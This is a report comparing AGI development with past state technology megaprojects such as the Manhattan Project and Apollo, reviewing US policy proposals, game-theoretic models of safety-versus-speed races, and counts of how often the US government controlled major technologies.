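# Historical analogies for AGI development: what past technology megaprojects show about state-led races and their risks

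## What is being compared, and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all economically and militarily important cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Politicians and analysts often compare its development with the large state technology programmes of the twentieth century. They most often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon in 1969. Some make the comparison because they want a similar programme for AGI. Others make it as a warning, because they expect governments to race for AGI as they once raced for missiles, and to be less cautious as a result. Both groups assume that the earlier programmes are a guide to how AGI development will go.

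### The Commission's proposal and the Genesis Mission

The comparison reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, recommended that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. Its twelve members advise Congress but cannot fund such a program themselves. They approved the report unanimously and, of its 32 recommendations, listed this one first among the ten they considered most important.

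The Commission made two fairly specific requests. It wanted the executive branch to have the authority and funds to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that the US government can use to make suppliers fill its orders ahead of other customers'. It did not specify a budget or an agency to run the programme. On paper, this looks more like large-scale government purchasing with priority over other customers than like a secret laboratory such as Los Alamos.

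The chapter that makes the proposal, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), also found that the United States led the world in AI models and total computing power, and that it and like-minded countries were ahead in advanced chips. The Commission still called for a crash programme because it worried that China was advancing quickly in a field where, it believed, whoever secures the lead will tip the balance of power.

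A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) opens by describing a race for dominance in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its instructions, however, concern the use of AI in scientific research, and it never mentions AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, must build a computing platform that joins its supercomputers to the federal government's scientific datasets. Researchers are to use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them, "subject to available appropriations".

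The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and is not a programme for building a more general AI system. Its grants fit that description. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced $159 million for twelve projects, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will simulate a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures, and others will design enzymes or chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

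The funding is not on a wartime scale either. FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that Senate appropriators had drafted a cap of about $468 million on Genesis-related work. About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar contributions. Darío Gil, the mission's director, conceded that limited funding was keeping it smaller than it should be.

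*Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration have likened the mission's scale to that of both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Rick Stevens, one of its architects, compares its ambition to Apollo's and its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026). These comparisons cover scale, ambition and urgency but leave open whether the programmes work in similar ways, and here Genesis differs from both. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, and according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil and the laboratory directors would not name a single moonshot by which to judge it. That is reasonable for a science programme, but the Manhattan Project had one goal, and the test explosion of July 1945 clearly showed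 that it had succeeded.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ, and so does the point at which a race to build it would end. The Commission's demanding definition is a system that is as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, left the definition to its contributors and reports that most settled on similar elements: valuable tasks, human level or better, a general range and some autonomy. A system that could do the work of a chip designer, a tax lawyer and a logistics officer would be a fair candidate,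 but one that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not, however well it did so. The arrival of AGI is also harder to date than a Moon landing. The 2026 paper notes that many expect it within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already happened.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every cognitive task. Such a system would far outdo the leading mathematician, chemist and general at their own work. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) contrasts this usage with the researchers' sense. When the Department of Energy announces "Super Intelligence" for geothermal wells, it means present-day AI.

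A technology megaproject spends a noticeable share of national resources on a single technical goal, under unified direction. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both qualify. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The $1.2 billion that Congress refused Genesis is roughly an eightieth of that. By this standard, Genesis is too small and too varied to be a megaproject.

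In a state-led race, governments fund, direct or push technical work in order to reach a capability before a rival does. The American and Soviet Moon programmes were such a race. Two companies hurrying to release a chatbot are in one only if governments are behind them. Specialists have no settled meaning for "race". In an article cited in the RAND collection, for example, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate AI races between the United States and China alone.

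People race because they expect a first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a capability before a rival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some writers expect AGI to bring a much larger benefit, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The atomic monopoly never gave the United States such a lead, since it did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

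A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself threaten another, which then responds in kind. President Reagan presented the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 as a shield against nuclear missiles, but Soviet planners had to consider that a country with a working shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Rendall and his co-authors see the same dilemma in AI. If one side believes that the other's AI systems might soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, it may become quicker to strike in a crisis, even if the belief is wrong.

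The last case depends on a perceived gap, meaning that decision-makers believed a rival was ahead or nearly ahead, whether or not it was. In the late 1950s, many American politicians were wrongly sure that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its real state. Such errors may be especially likely with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles.

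### Three questions

People who use these analogies usually ask three questions at once: whether states will lead a race for AGI, what makes governments accelerate, and whether racing makes the result less safe.

The Moon programme shows why these questions need separate answers. The American government led it. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, six weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first man in orbit, so the Soviet success clearly had something to do with the timing. In January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed three astronauts. Knowing that the government led the programme and why Kennedy proposed it isn't enough to tell whether the race caused their deaths. One would also need to know whether an unhurried agency would have built the same cabin and run the same test. After the fire, NASA flew no crew for more than twenty months while it redesigned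 the spacecraft, even though the Soviet programme was still running.

People writing about AI now show the same separation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both assume rivalry over AGI but draw opposite lessons about speed. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, which a faster and more open race might shorten. Brundage, who forecasts AI capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that doing so causes more harm as AI becomes more capable.

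They disagree partly over what "safe" means. Kreps is mainly concerned with war by miscalculation, while Brundage also considers accidents and misuse. Rendall and his co-authors also distinguish the danger of war from the danger that people lose control of the technology. A quick finish could leave less time for a misunderstanding between governments, but also less time for testing. The history of safety effort, meaning the time, money or performance that people give up to make a technology less likely to cause harm, is most relevant to accidents and loss of control.

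### The programmes

Most of the history in this report comes from six programmes or groups of related programmes. The "declared rival" is the competitor that leaders or promoters named at the time, whether or not it was a real threat.

| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Declared rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | 1942–1946 | United States, with Britain and Canada | Nazi Germany | US aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945; Germany never came close to having one |
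| Long-range ballistic missiles | 1954 to early 1960s | US Air Force | Soviet Union | A Soviet missile flew first, in 1957; by 1961 the United States had more in service |
| Moon landing (Apollo) | 1961–1972 | United States (NASA) | Soviet Union | Six landings from 1969; no Soviet crew ever landed |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | US Department of Defense | Soviet Union | Much research, no working shield |
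| Fifth Generation computing | 1982–1992 | Japan's trade and industry ministry | US computer makers, above all IBM | Prototype machines, little commercial use |
| Supersonic airliners | 1962 to late 1970s | Britain and France; United States; Soviet Union | One another | Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers but never repaid their cost; Congress stopped the American aircraft in 1971 |

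### How a past case can count as evidence

These six cases are famous, most are American, and several are famous because they succeeded. This non-random selection limits what they can prove, though it does not make them useless.

A past case is informative when the causes of its outcome could also operate now. The state led the Manhattan Project partly because separating uranium and making plutonium took enormous plants with no commercial customer in sight. If companies will pay for advanced AI out of their own revenue and their investors' money, that reason is missing, and the project is weak evidence that governments must take the lead. But the project also began because scientists and officials feared a German bomb effort that they could not observe, and governments could have the same fear about a rival's AI program. The project can therefore be a decent guide to what makes governments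 hurry even if it is a poor guide to who will lead a race.

Selection effects arise when the cases people examine are not typical of all cases. As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of rushed programmes suffer a serious accident if racing erodes safety, and 20 percent do if it does not. Someone who considers the two possibilities equally likely picks a rushed programme without knowing how it ended, and finds that it had an accident. Because an accident is twice as likely if racing erodes safety, their probability that it does should rise from 50 to about 67 percent. If they had instead picked the programme because it had a notorious accident, they would have been certain to find one whether or not racing erodes safety, so finding it should not change their estimate. The case may still be worth studying, since an inquiry can reveal whether a manager overruled an engineer to meet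 a deadline, but it cannot show how often that happens.

Successes raise the same difficulty. In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham bases his case for a National AGI Consortium on three American partnerships between government and industry: the War Production Board of the Second World War; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers that began in the 1980s. He counts all three as successes and may be right, but he doesn't count the similarly designed partnerships that failed. Without that count, there is no base rate (the share of such partnerships that succeeded) for judging the proposed consortium.

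SEMATECH also illustrates the missing counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without one of the factors. The government and the consortium's member companies each gave it nearly $900 million, and Pham credits it with the American chip industry's return to world leadership by the early 1990s. But over the same years, Washington pressed Japan into a trade agreement on chips, Intel left memory chips for processors, and Japan's economy slumped. Nobody observed how far the industry would have recovered without SEMATECH.

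Researchers cannot rerun a historical programme without its rival to see what difference the race made. They can instead compare programmes that had rivals with similar ones that had none, though the two groups usually differ in other ways too. They can also compare a single programme before and after its rival dropped out. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so by then the German threat was not what kept the project going. This does not show whether anyone would have started the project in 1942 without that threat.

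## Theory: models of a race in which safety costs speed

Game theorists can isolate the effect of rivalry in a formal model of a race by removing the rival and seeing what changes. They specify who is competing, what each competitor can choose and what each gets from every outcome. They then work out what the competitors would do if each pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. Usually they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. If competitors in equilibrium take less care than a lone developer would, the rivalry accounts for the difference.

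Nearly all the models that researchers have applied to AGI start from the premise that safety effort slows a competitor down. The models contain no data on whether it does, but researchers can use them to work out when rivalry would make that trade-off dangerous.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the founding model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

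A team with capability 1.5 and safety level 0.9, for example, scores 0.6. It loses to a weaker team with capability 1.0 and safety level 0.3, which scores 0.7. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

Each team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

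Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team gets s from its own project instead of (1 − e) × s from an equally careful rival's. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), which is the equilibrium safety level. If that number exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, so their race would end in disaster half the time.

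The table below gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

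The more surprising result is that information raises the risk, because a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it has little to lose by taking risks, while a team that doesn't know its strength must assume an average chance of winning and has more to lose.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, and would then get about s − Δ from winning. If it gives up, it gets (1 − e) × s. So if the leader's safety level exceeds Δ/e, the second team does better by overtaking. With maximal enmity, a lead of 0.3 limits the leader to a safety level of 0.3, while a lead of 1 allows full safety. When capabilities vary widely, a close second is more common than a field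 in which every team is weak, so the risk is higher when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If enmity and μ are both low, the order can reverse. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the formulas give a 78 percent risk when each knows only its own capability and 67 percent when each knows both.

These results assume that the highest score always wins, but research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a probability of winning. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1 and 88 percent of the time when m = 10. Risk mostly rises with m, because at low decisiveness luck matters so much that cutting corners gains a state very little, and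 both states stay careful.

This changes the finding about information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because the benefit when some states discover they are far apart and stop competing outweighs the harm when others discover they are close. One possible practical rule is to publish capabilities early, while nobody knows which approach will work, and to be more cautious about publishing them later, when the remaining steps are clear. The rule depends on a good estimate of m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is difficult to quantify.

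The same paper also considers a version of the model in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, as it would if every contestant ran dangerous tests along the way. Both sides then take less care, since each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s, in which the supposed Soviet lead did not exist, and the launch of Sputnik, which showed publicly that the two sides were close. For these two cases, it gives evidence that the United States sped up, but not that it took less care, which is what the model is about.

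### The two-country game

A government considering a crash programme has a cruder choice than a team setting its safety level. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, which in the model means moving resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one gets AGI first.

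The country that is first receives A and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. This loss is best treated as an expected value, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 counts as 10.

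Take the case in which the rival is cautious. A country that is cautious too can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from accelerating:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the rival accelerates, a cautious country can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c, and one that also accelerates can expect 0.5A + 0.5B − c. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), which doesn't depend on c because the country incurs c either way. In this model, acceleration is always the best reply to acceleration, and the size of c affects a country's choice only when its rival holds back.

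Let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Then (0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 20) = 16, so a country facing a cautious rival accelerates if c is below 16 and holds back if c is above 16. The table below gives the expected payoffs when c = 10, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| c = 10 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 cautious | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

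This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Here acceleration is the dominant strategy, meaning that it is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. A country that accelerates gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival does not accelerate, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each.

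With c = 25 the game changes.

| c = 25 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 cautious | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

If its rival is cautious, a country now prefers to be cautious too (60 versus 51). If its rival accelerates, it still prefers to accelerate (35 versus 19). This is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to match the other's choice and both prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration.

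In the prisoner's dilemma, a country will accelerate even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so diplomatic reassurance is useless without some penalty for cheating. In the coordination game, reassurance is enough if both sides believe it. An inspection regime with no power to punish could therefore work in the coordination game but fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the risks of acceleration and the first-mover advantage, which makes the case for racing sound stronger than it is. The first-mover advantage in the example is 80, but the threshold is only 16, because accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to just 70 percent. If accelerating made less difference, with x = 0.45, the threshold would be 4. Even if it guaranteed victory, the threshold would be 40. Anyone who thinks the race for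 AGI is a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs to believe that the expected harm to their own country is less than half of the first-mover advantage, and often much less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that advocates of racing model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that model. They argue that racing endangers the winner too, and they doubt that winning would let a country dominate the others. In RAND's terms, they think c is larger and A − B is smaller than the advocates suppose. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to do so. They also point out that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races.

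### Who pays when the cautious country wins

In RAND's model, both countries lose c once either accelerates, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. This fits some dangers, since a crash programme could provoke a war whether or not it succeeds. But if the main danger is that a hastily built AGI escapes control, the cautious country averts it, at least for the moment, by winning the race.

The following variant is this report's own calculation, not RAND's. It assumes that both countries lose c only when an accelerating country wins, and it keeps A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Two cautious countries still get 60 each, and two accelerating ones still get 60 − c each. If only one accelerates, it wins 70 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 76 − 0.7c and its cautious rival's is 44 − 0.7c.

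Against a cautious rival, accelerating is the better choice if 76 − 0.7c is more than 60, which means c is below about 23. Against an accelerating rival, it is better if 60 − c is more than 44 − 0.7c, which means c is below about 53. So acceleration is dominant when c is below about 23, the game is a coordination game between about 23 and 53, and caution is dominant above about 53. In that last range, a country would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing, because holding back still gives it a 30 percent chance of getting there first and averting the harm.

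RAND's version has no such range. Even with c at 1,000, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, because neither can reduce the danger by stopping alone. The familiar argument that a country must race because its rival is racing therefore depends heavily on an assumption about who causes the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than RAND, with a model in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the equilibrium conditions, so making it worse does not make either side more careful.

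Another recent model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), gives a result closer to the variant's. It has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or observe a moratorium. Racing makes a player likelier to win but lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so when W is small there is little reason to accept the extra danger, and self-interest can favour a moratorium. Like Armstrong's enmity and RAND's A − B, W measures how much worse it is to come second.

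### Races that last more than one round

Governments revise their pace with every budget, so a country that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even when a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, provided the players care enough about the future and do not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would cheat in that round and, reasoning backwards, in every round before it.

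AGI complicates this because it can arrive only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore suppose that in each round the game continues without AGI with probability p, and AGI arrives with probability 1 − p. When it arrives, the countries receive their final payoffs and the game ends. They also earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both are cautious, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

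They consider a pact with a "grim trigger", under which both countries are cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A little rearrangement of their condition shows that the pact holds if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is the cost c plus the better interim returns of a cautious world, both of which a cheat eventually loses. The right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats.

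Setting the interim returns to zero isolates the effect of p. In the example with c = 10, which was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, the condition then becomes 10 > 16 × (1 − p). If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains only 1.6 and the pact holds easily. If it has an 80 percent chance, cheating gains 12.8 and the pact fails. A country that accelerates just before AGI arrives has probably won before anyone can retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter it. That threat is weakest when AGI seems near, which is when both governments would most want the pact to hold.

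A round is, in effect, the time one country needs to notice that the other has accelerated and to respond. Faster detection shortens the round and makes AGI less likely to arrive within it, so inspection helps here too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a compatible result for two firms advancing under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as showing that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safer applies to a different setting, in which teams choose once and cannot make a pact, so they can use information only to compete.

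A pact may also need to offer the laggard something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither side has a reason to break the pact, even if no outside party enforces it.

### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how safety research, an obvious remedy for the dangers a technology race may create, could backfire.

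In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger, so each state has a reason to wait, but its rival may deploy first. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race.

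In one numerical example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it before mastering the technology. Between about 17 and 20 percent, they use it only if they are level. Below about 17 percent, both use it straight away.

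Now suppose that engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 25 percent to 15. Stafford and colleagues plot the overall chance that the race ends in disaster but don't list the figures. Their parameter values imply that it rises from about 4 percent to about 16, assuming that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. The chance rises because both states now use a version that neither would have used before, an effect the researchers call risk compensation. Once the states are deploying their most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help milder rivals.

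They also qualify the idea that close races are the most dangerous. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning gives up. But a laggard that hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with an immature technology may gamble on it. It would become more careful if it caught up, so in this situation a tie is safer than a gap.

### What history and experiments could test

These models make predictions that can be tested. All of them imply that competitors take no more care, and generally less, as losing becomes worse. They therefore predict that programmes racing an enemy will skimp on safety more than those racing a friend. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues also predicts that care will decline late in a programme, once the engineers know what remains to be done.

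In RAND's model, leaders in a coordination game should slow down when they learn that a feared rival is not racing. If they keep going, either acceleration was their dominant strategy or something other than the rival was driving them, such as prestige or an organisation's wish to protect its budget. An observer could not easily tell which, but a programme that never slows on such news would give little reason to think that fear of the rival was sustaining it.

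The models disagree about close races. Armstrong's model implies that a leader cuts corners on safety when it knows a rival is just behind, while that of Stafford and colleagues implies that a determined laggard can be more reckless than either side in a tie. Archives might show which happened in past races. Researchers can change the gap while holding everything else constant in laboratory games such as the one in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development.

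These tests do not cover other matters that the models take for granted. RAND assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow, so its game cannot help determine whether states will lead a race for AGI. RAND also assumes that AGI will certainly arrive, that only one country will get it first, and that both countries agree on A, B, c and x. If two governments disagree about c, one could be convinced that it is in a prisoner's dilemma while the other hopes to coordinate.

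The models' most important assumption is that developing faster means developing less safely. Armstrong and Emery-Xu subtract safety from performance, RAND defines acceleration as giving less priority to risk mitigation, and Stafford makes the most powerful version the most dangerous. If the assumption is true, the models show how rivalry can push competitors to take risks they would not take alone, but they cannot establish the assumption itself. The literature does not always make this clear. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the trade-off an assumption of their own, but cite *Racing to the Precipice* among the works that have argued for it, when *Racing to the Precipice* simply assumes it.

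The trade-off may not always hold. Much testing serves both safety and speed, since a rocket that explodes on the pad also sets its programme back. Advocates of racing argue that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to make AI act as its developers intend, so slower development would also slow safety work. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could turn the public against AI and stall the country that hurried. If x were above one half, hurrying would make a country less likely to finish first, which would remove the temptation on which their prisoner's dilemma depends.

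## Counts and costs: how often states have led major technologies

RAND's two-country game assumes that governments set the pace of AGI development. Counting how often governments controlled important technologies in the past is one way to judge that assumption, and an unpublished list by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways makes this possible. The list has the equivalent of 27.5 technologies from 1880 to 2023, of three kinds: general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious goals that a scientific field deliberately pursued, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

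### How often the US government was in control

A second researcher adjusted a few entries and counted the cases in which the US government had control, meaning it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. A joint project with companies or allies counts if it meets this threshold, even if the government doesn't own the patents. Regulating an industry is not enough by itself.

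By this definition, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies, or 28 percent. Technologies with several developers can count as fractions, such as one third for the electronic computer. The researcher gave no margins of error, so the last column below shows rough 95 percent intervals calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share | Rough 95% interval |
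|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% | 16–59% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% | 6–48% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% | 10–46% |

"War or cold war" covers the two world wars and the Cold War. A technology is "high cost" if its final developer spent a share of GDP that would come to more than $1 billion in today's economy.

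Government control looks much more common in wartime and for expensive technologies, but the sample is too small to establish either difference. If the government had controlled two of the eight expensive technologies instead of three, the rate would have been 25 percent, almost the same as for the cheaper ones. The wartime rate could plausibly be anything from about 18 percentage points below the peacetime rate to 43 points above it. Reliably detecting a real difference between 35 and 19 percent would require well over 100 technologies in each group, and there may not be that many of comparable importance. Nearly all the wartime cases also come from 1914 to 1991, so something else about that period could explain a difference.

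The researcher also adjusted the rate to suit AGI. Counting each expensive technology three times, because AI development is expensive, raises the overall rate to 31 percent. Assuming ten years of cold war between the United States and China gives about 30 percent, and assuming ten years of peace gives about 20 percent. All three estimates are well within the interval for the unadjusted rate, so the adjustments add little.

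The list also shows no clear decline in government control over time, apart from a peak around 1945, but with so few cases a decline could easily go unnoticed. The American share of research spending has fallen, but perhaps less than people think. Among seven of the world's ten largest economies, the researcher put it at 52 percent in 1961 and 39 percent in 2020.

### What counts as control

The 28 percent figure also depends on how some debatable cases are coded. One reader objected that the list treats the decoding of the human genome as free of government control, although the US government initiated, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The same reader objected to coding the aeroplane as private, since aircraft companies worked for the government during the Second World War. Anderson-Samways had coded it that way because the Wright brothers had no government ties when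 they invented it. Recoding both as government-controlled would raise the overall rate to 35 percent.

The aeroplane raises the more general problem of deciding when a technology was invented. Another reader argued that, by the standard applied to the Wright brothers, AI could never count as government-controlled, because academics invented neural networks long ago with little government involvement. The researcher accepted that the list is inconsistent about this, but replied that nobody knows which step will be crucial for AGI. The choice of step matters because a government could leave the work to companies for years and take over shortly before it is finished. Whether history offers a precedent for that depends on the stage at which one judges who was in charge of past projects.

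It is also unclear how the technologies were chosen. The list has entries as broad as nanotechnology and as narrow as extending the range of hosts that a virus can infect. The researcher acknowledged that it leaves out CRISPR, the gene-editing method, and the F-35 fighter. Adding those two would hardly change the result, since university scientists developed CRISPR and governments commissioned the F-35. But without a rule for what belongs on the list, someone who chose more weapons and fewer laboratory techniques could get a much higher rate.

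The count has two further limits as evidence about state-led races. It counts only control by the US government as state control, so the share controlled by any government must be at least 28 percent. It also covers only technologies that were successfully developed, which leaves out the failed state programmes discussed later. The count can therefore suggest who tends to control a technology when it is first developed, but not how often government crash programmes succeed.

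Even with these reservations, the count is useful evidence that governments have controlled important technologies often enough that nobody should rule it out for AGI, but too rarely to make something like the Manhattan Project the default expectation.

### What the bomb and the Moon landing cost

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a study for the Congressional Research Service, compares the costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Apollo cost $19.4 billion from fiscal year 1960 to 1973. The table gives Stine's figures in 2008 dollars and includes federal research on energy technology, which grew after the 1973 oil crisis.

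| Programme | Total | Average per year | Share of GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The energy programme cost more than either Apollo or the Manhattan Project, but it ran for 35 years, and few people would call it a crash programme. Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost the same share of GDP, but Apollo's share of federal spending was about twice as large, because the federal budget was much larger relative to the economy during the war.

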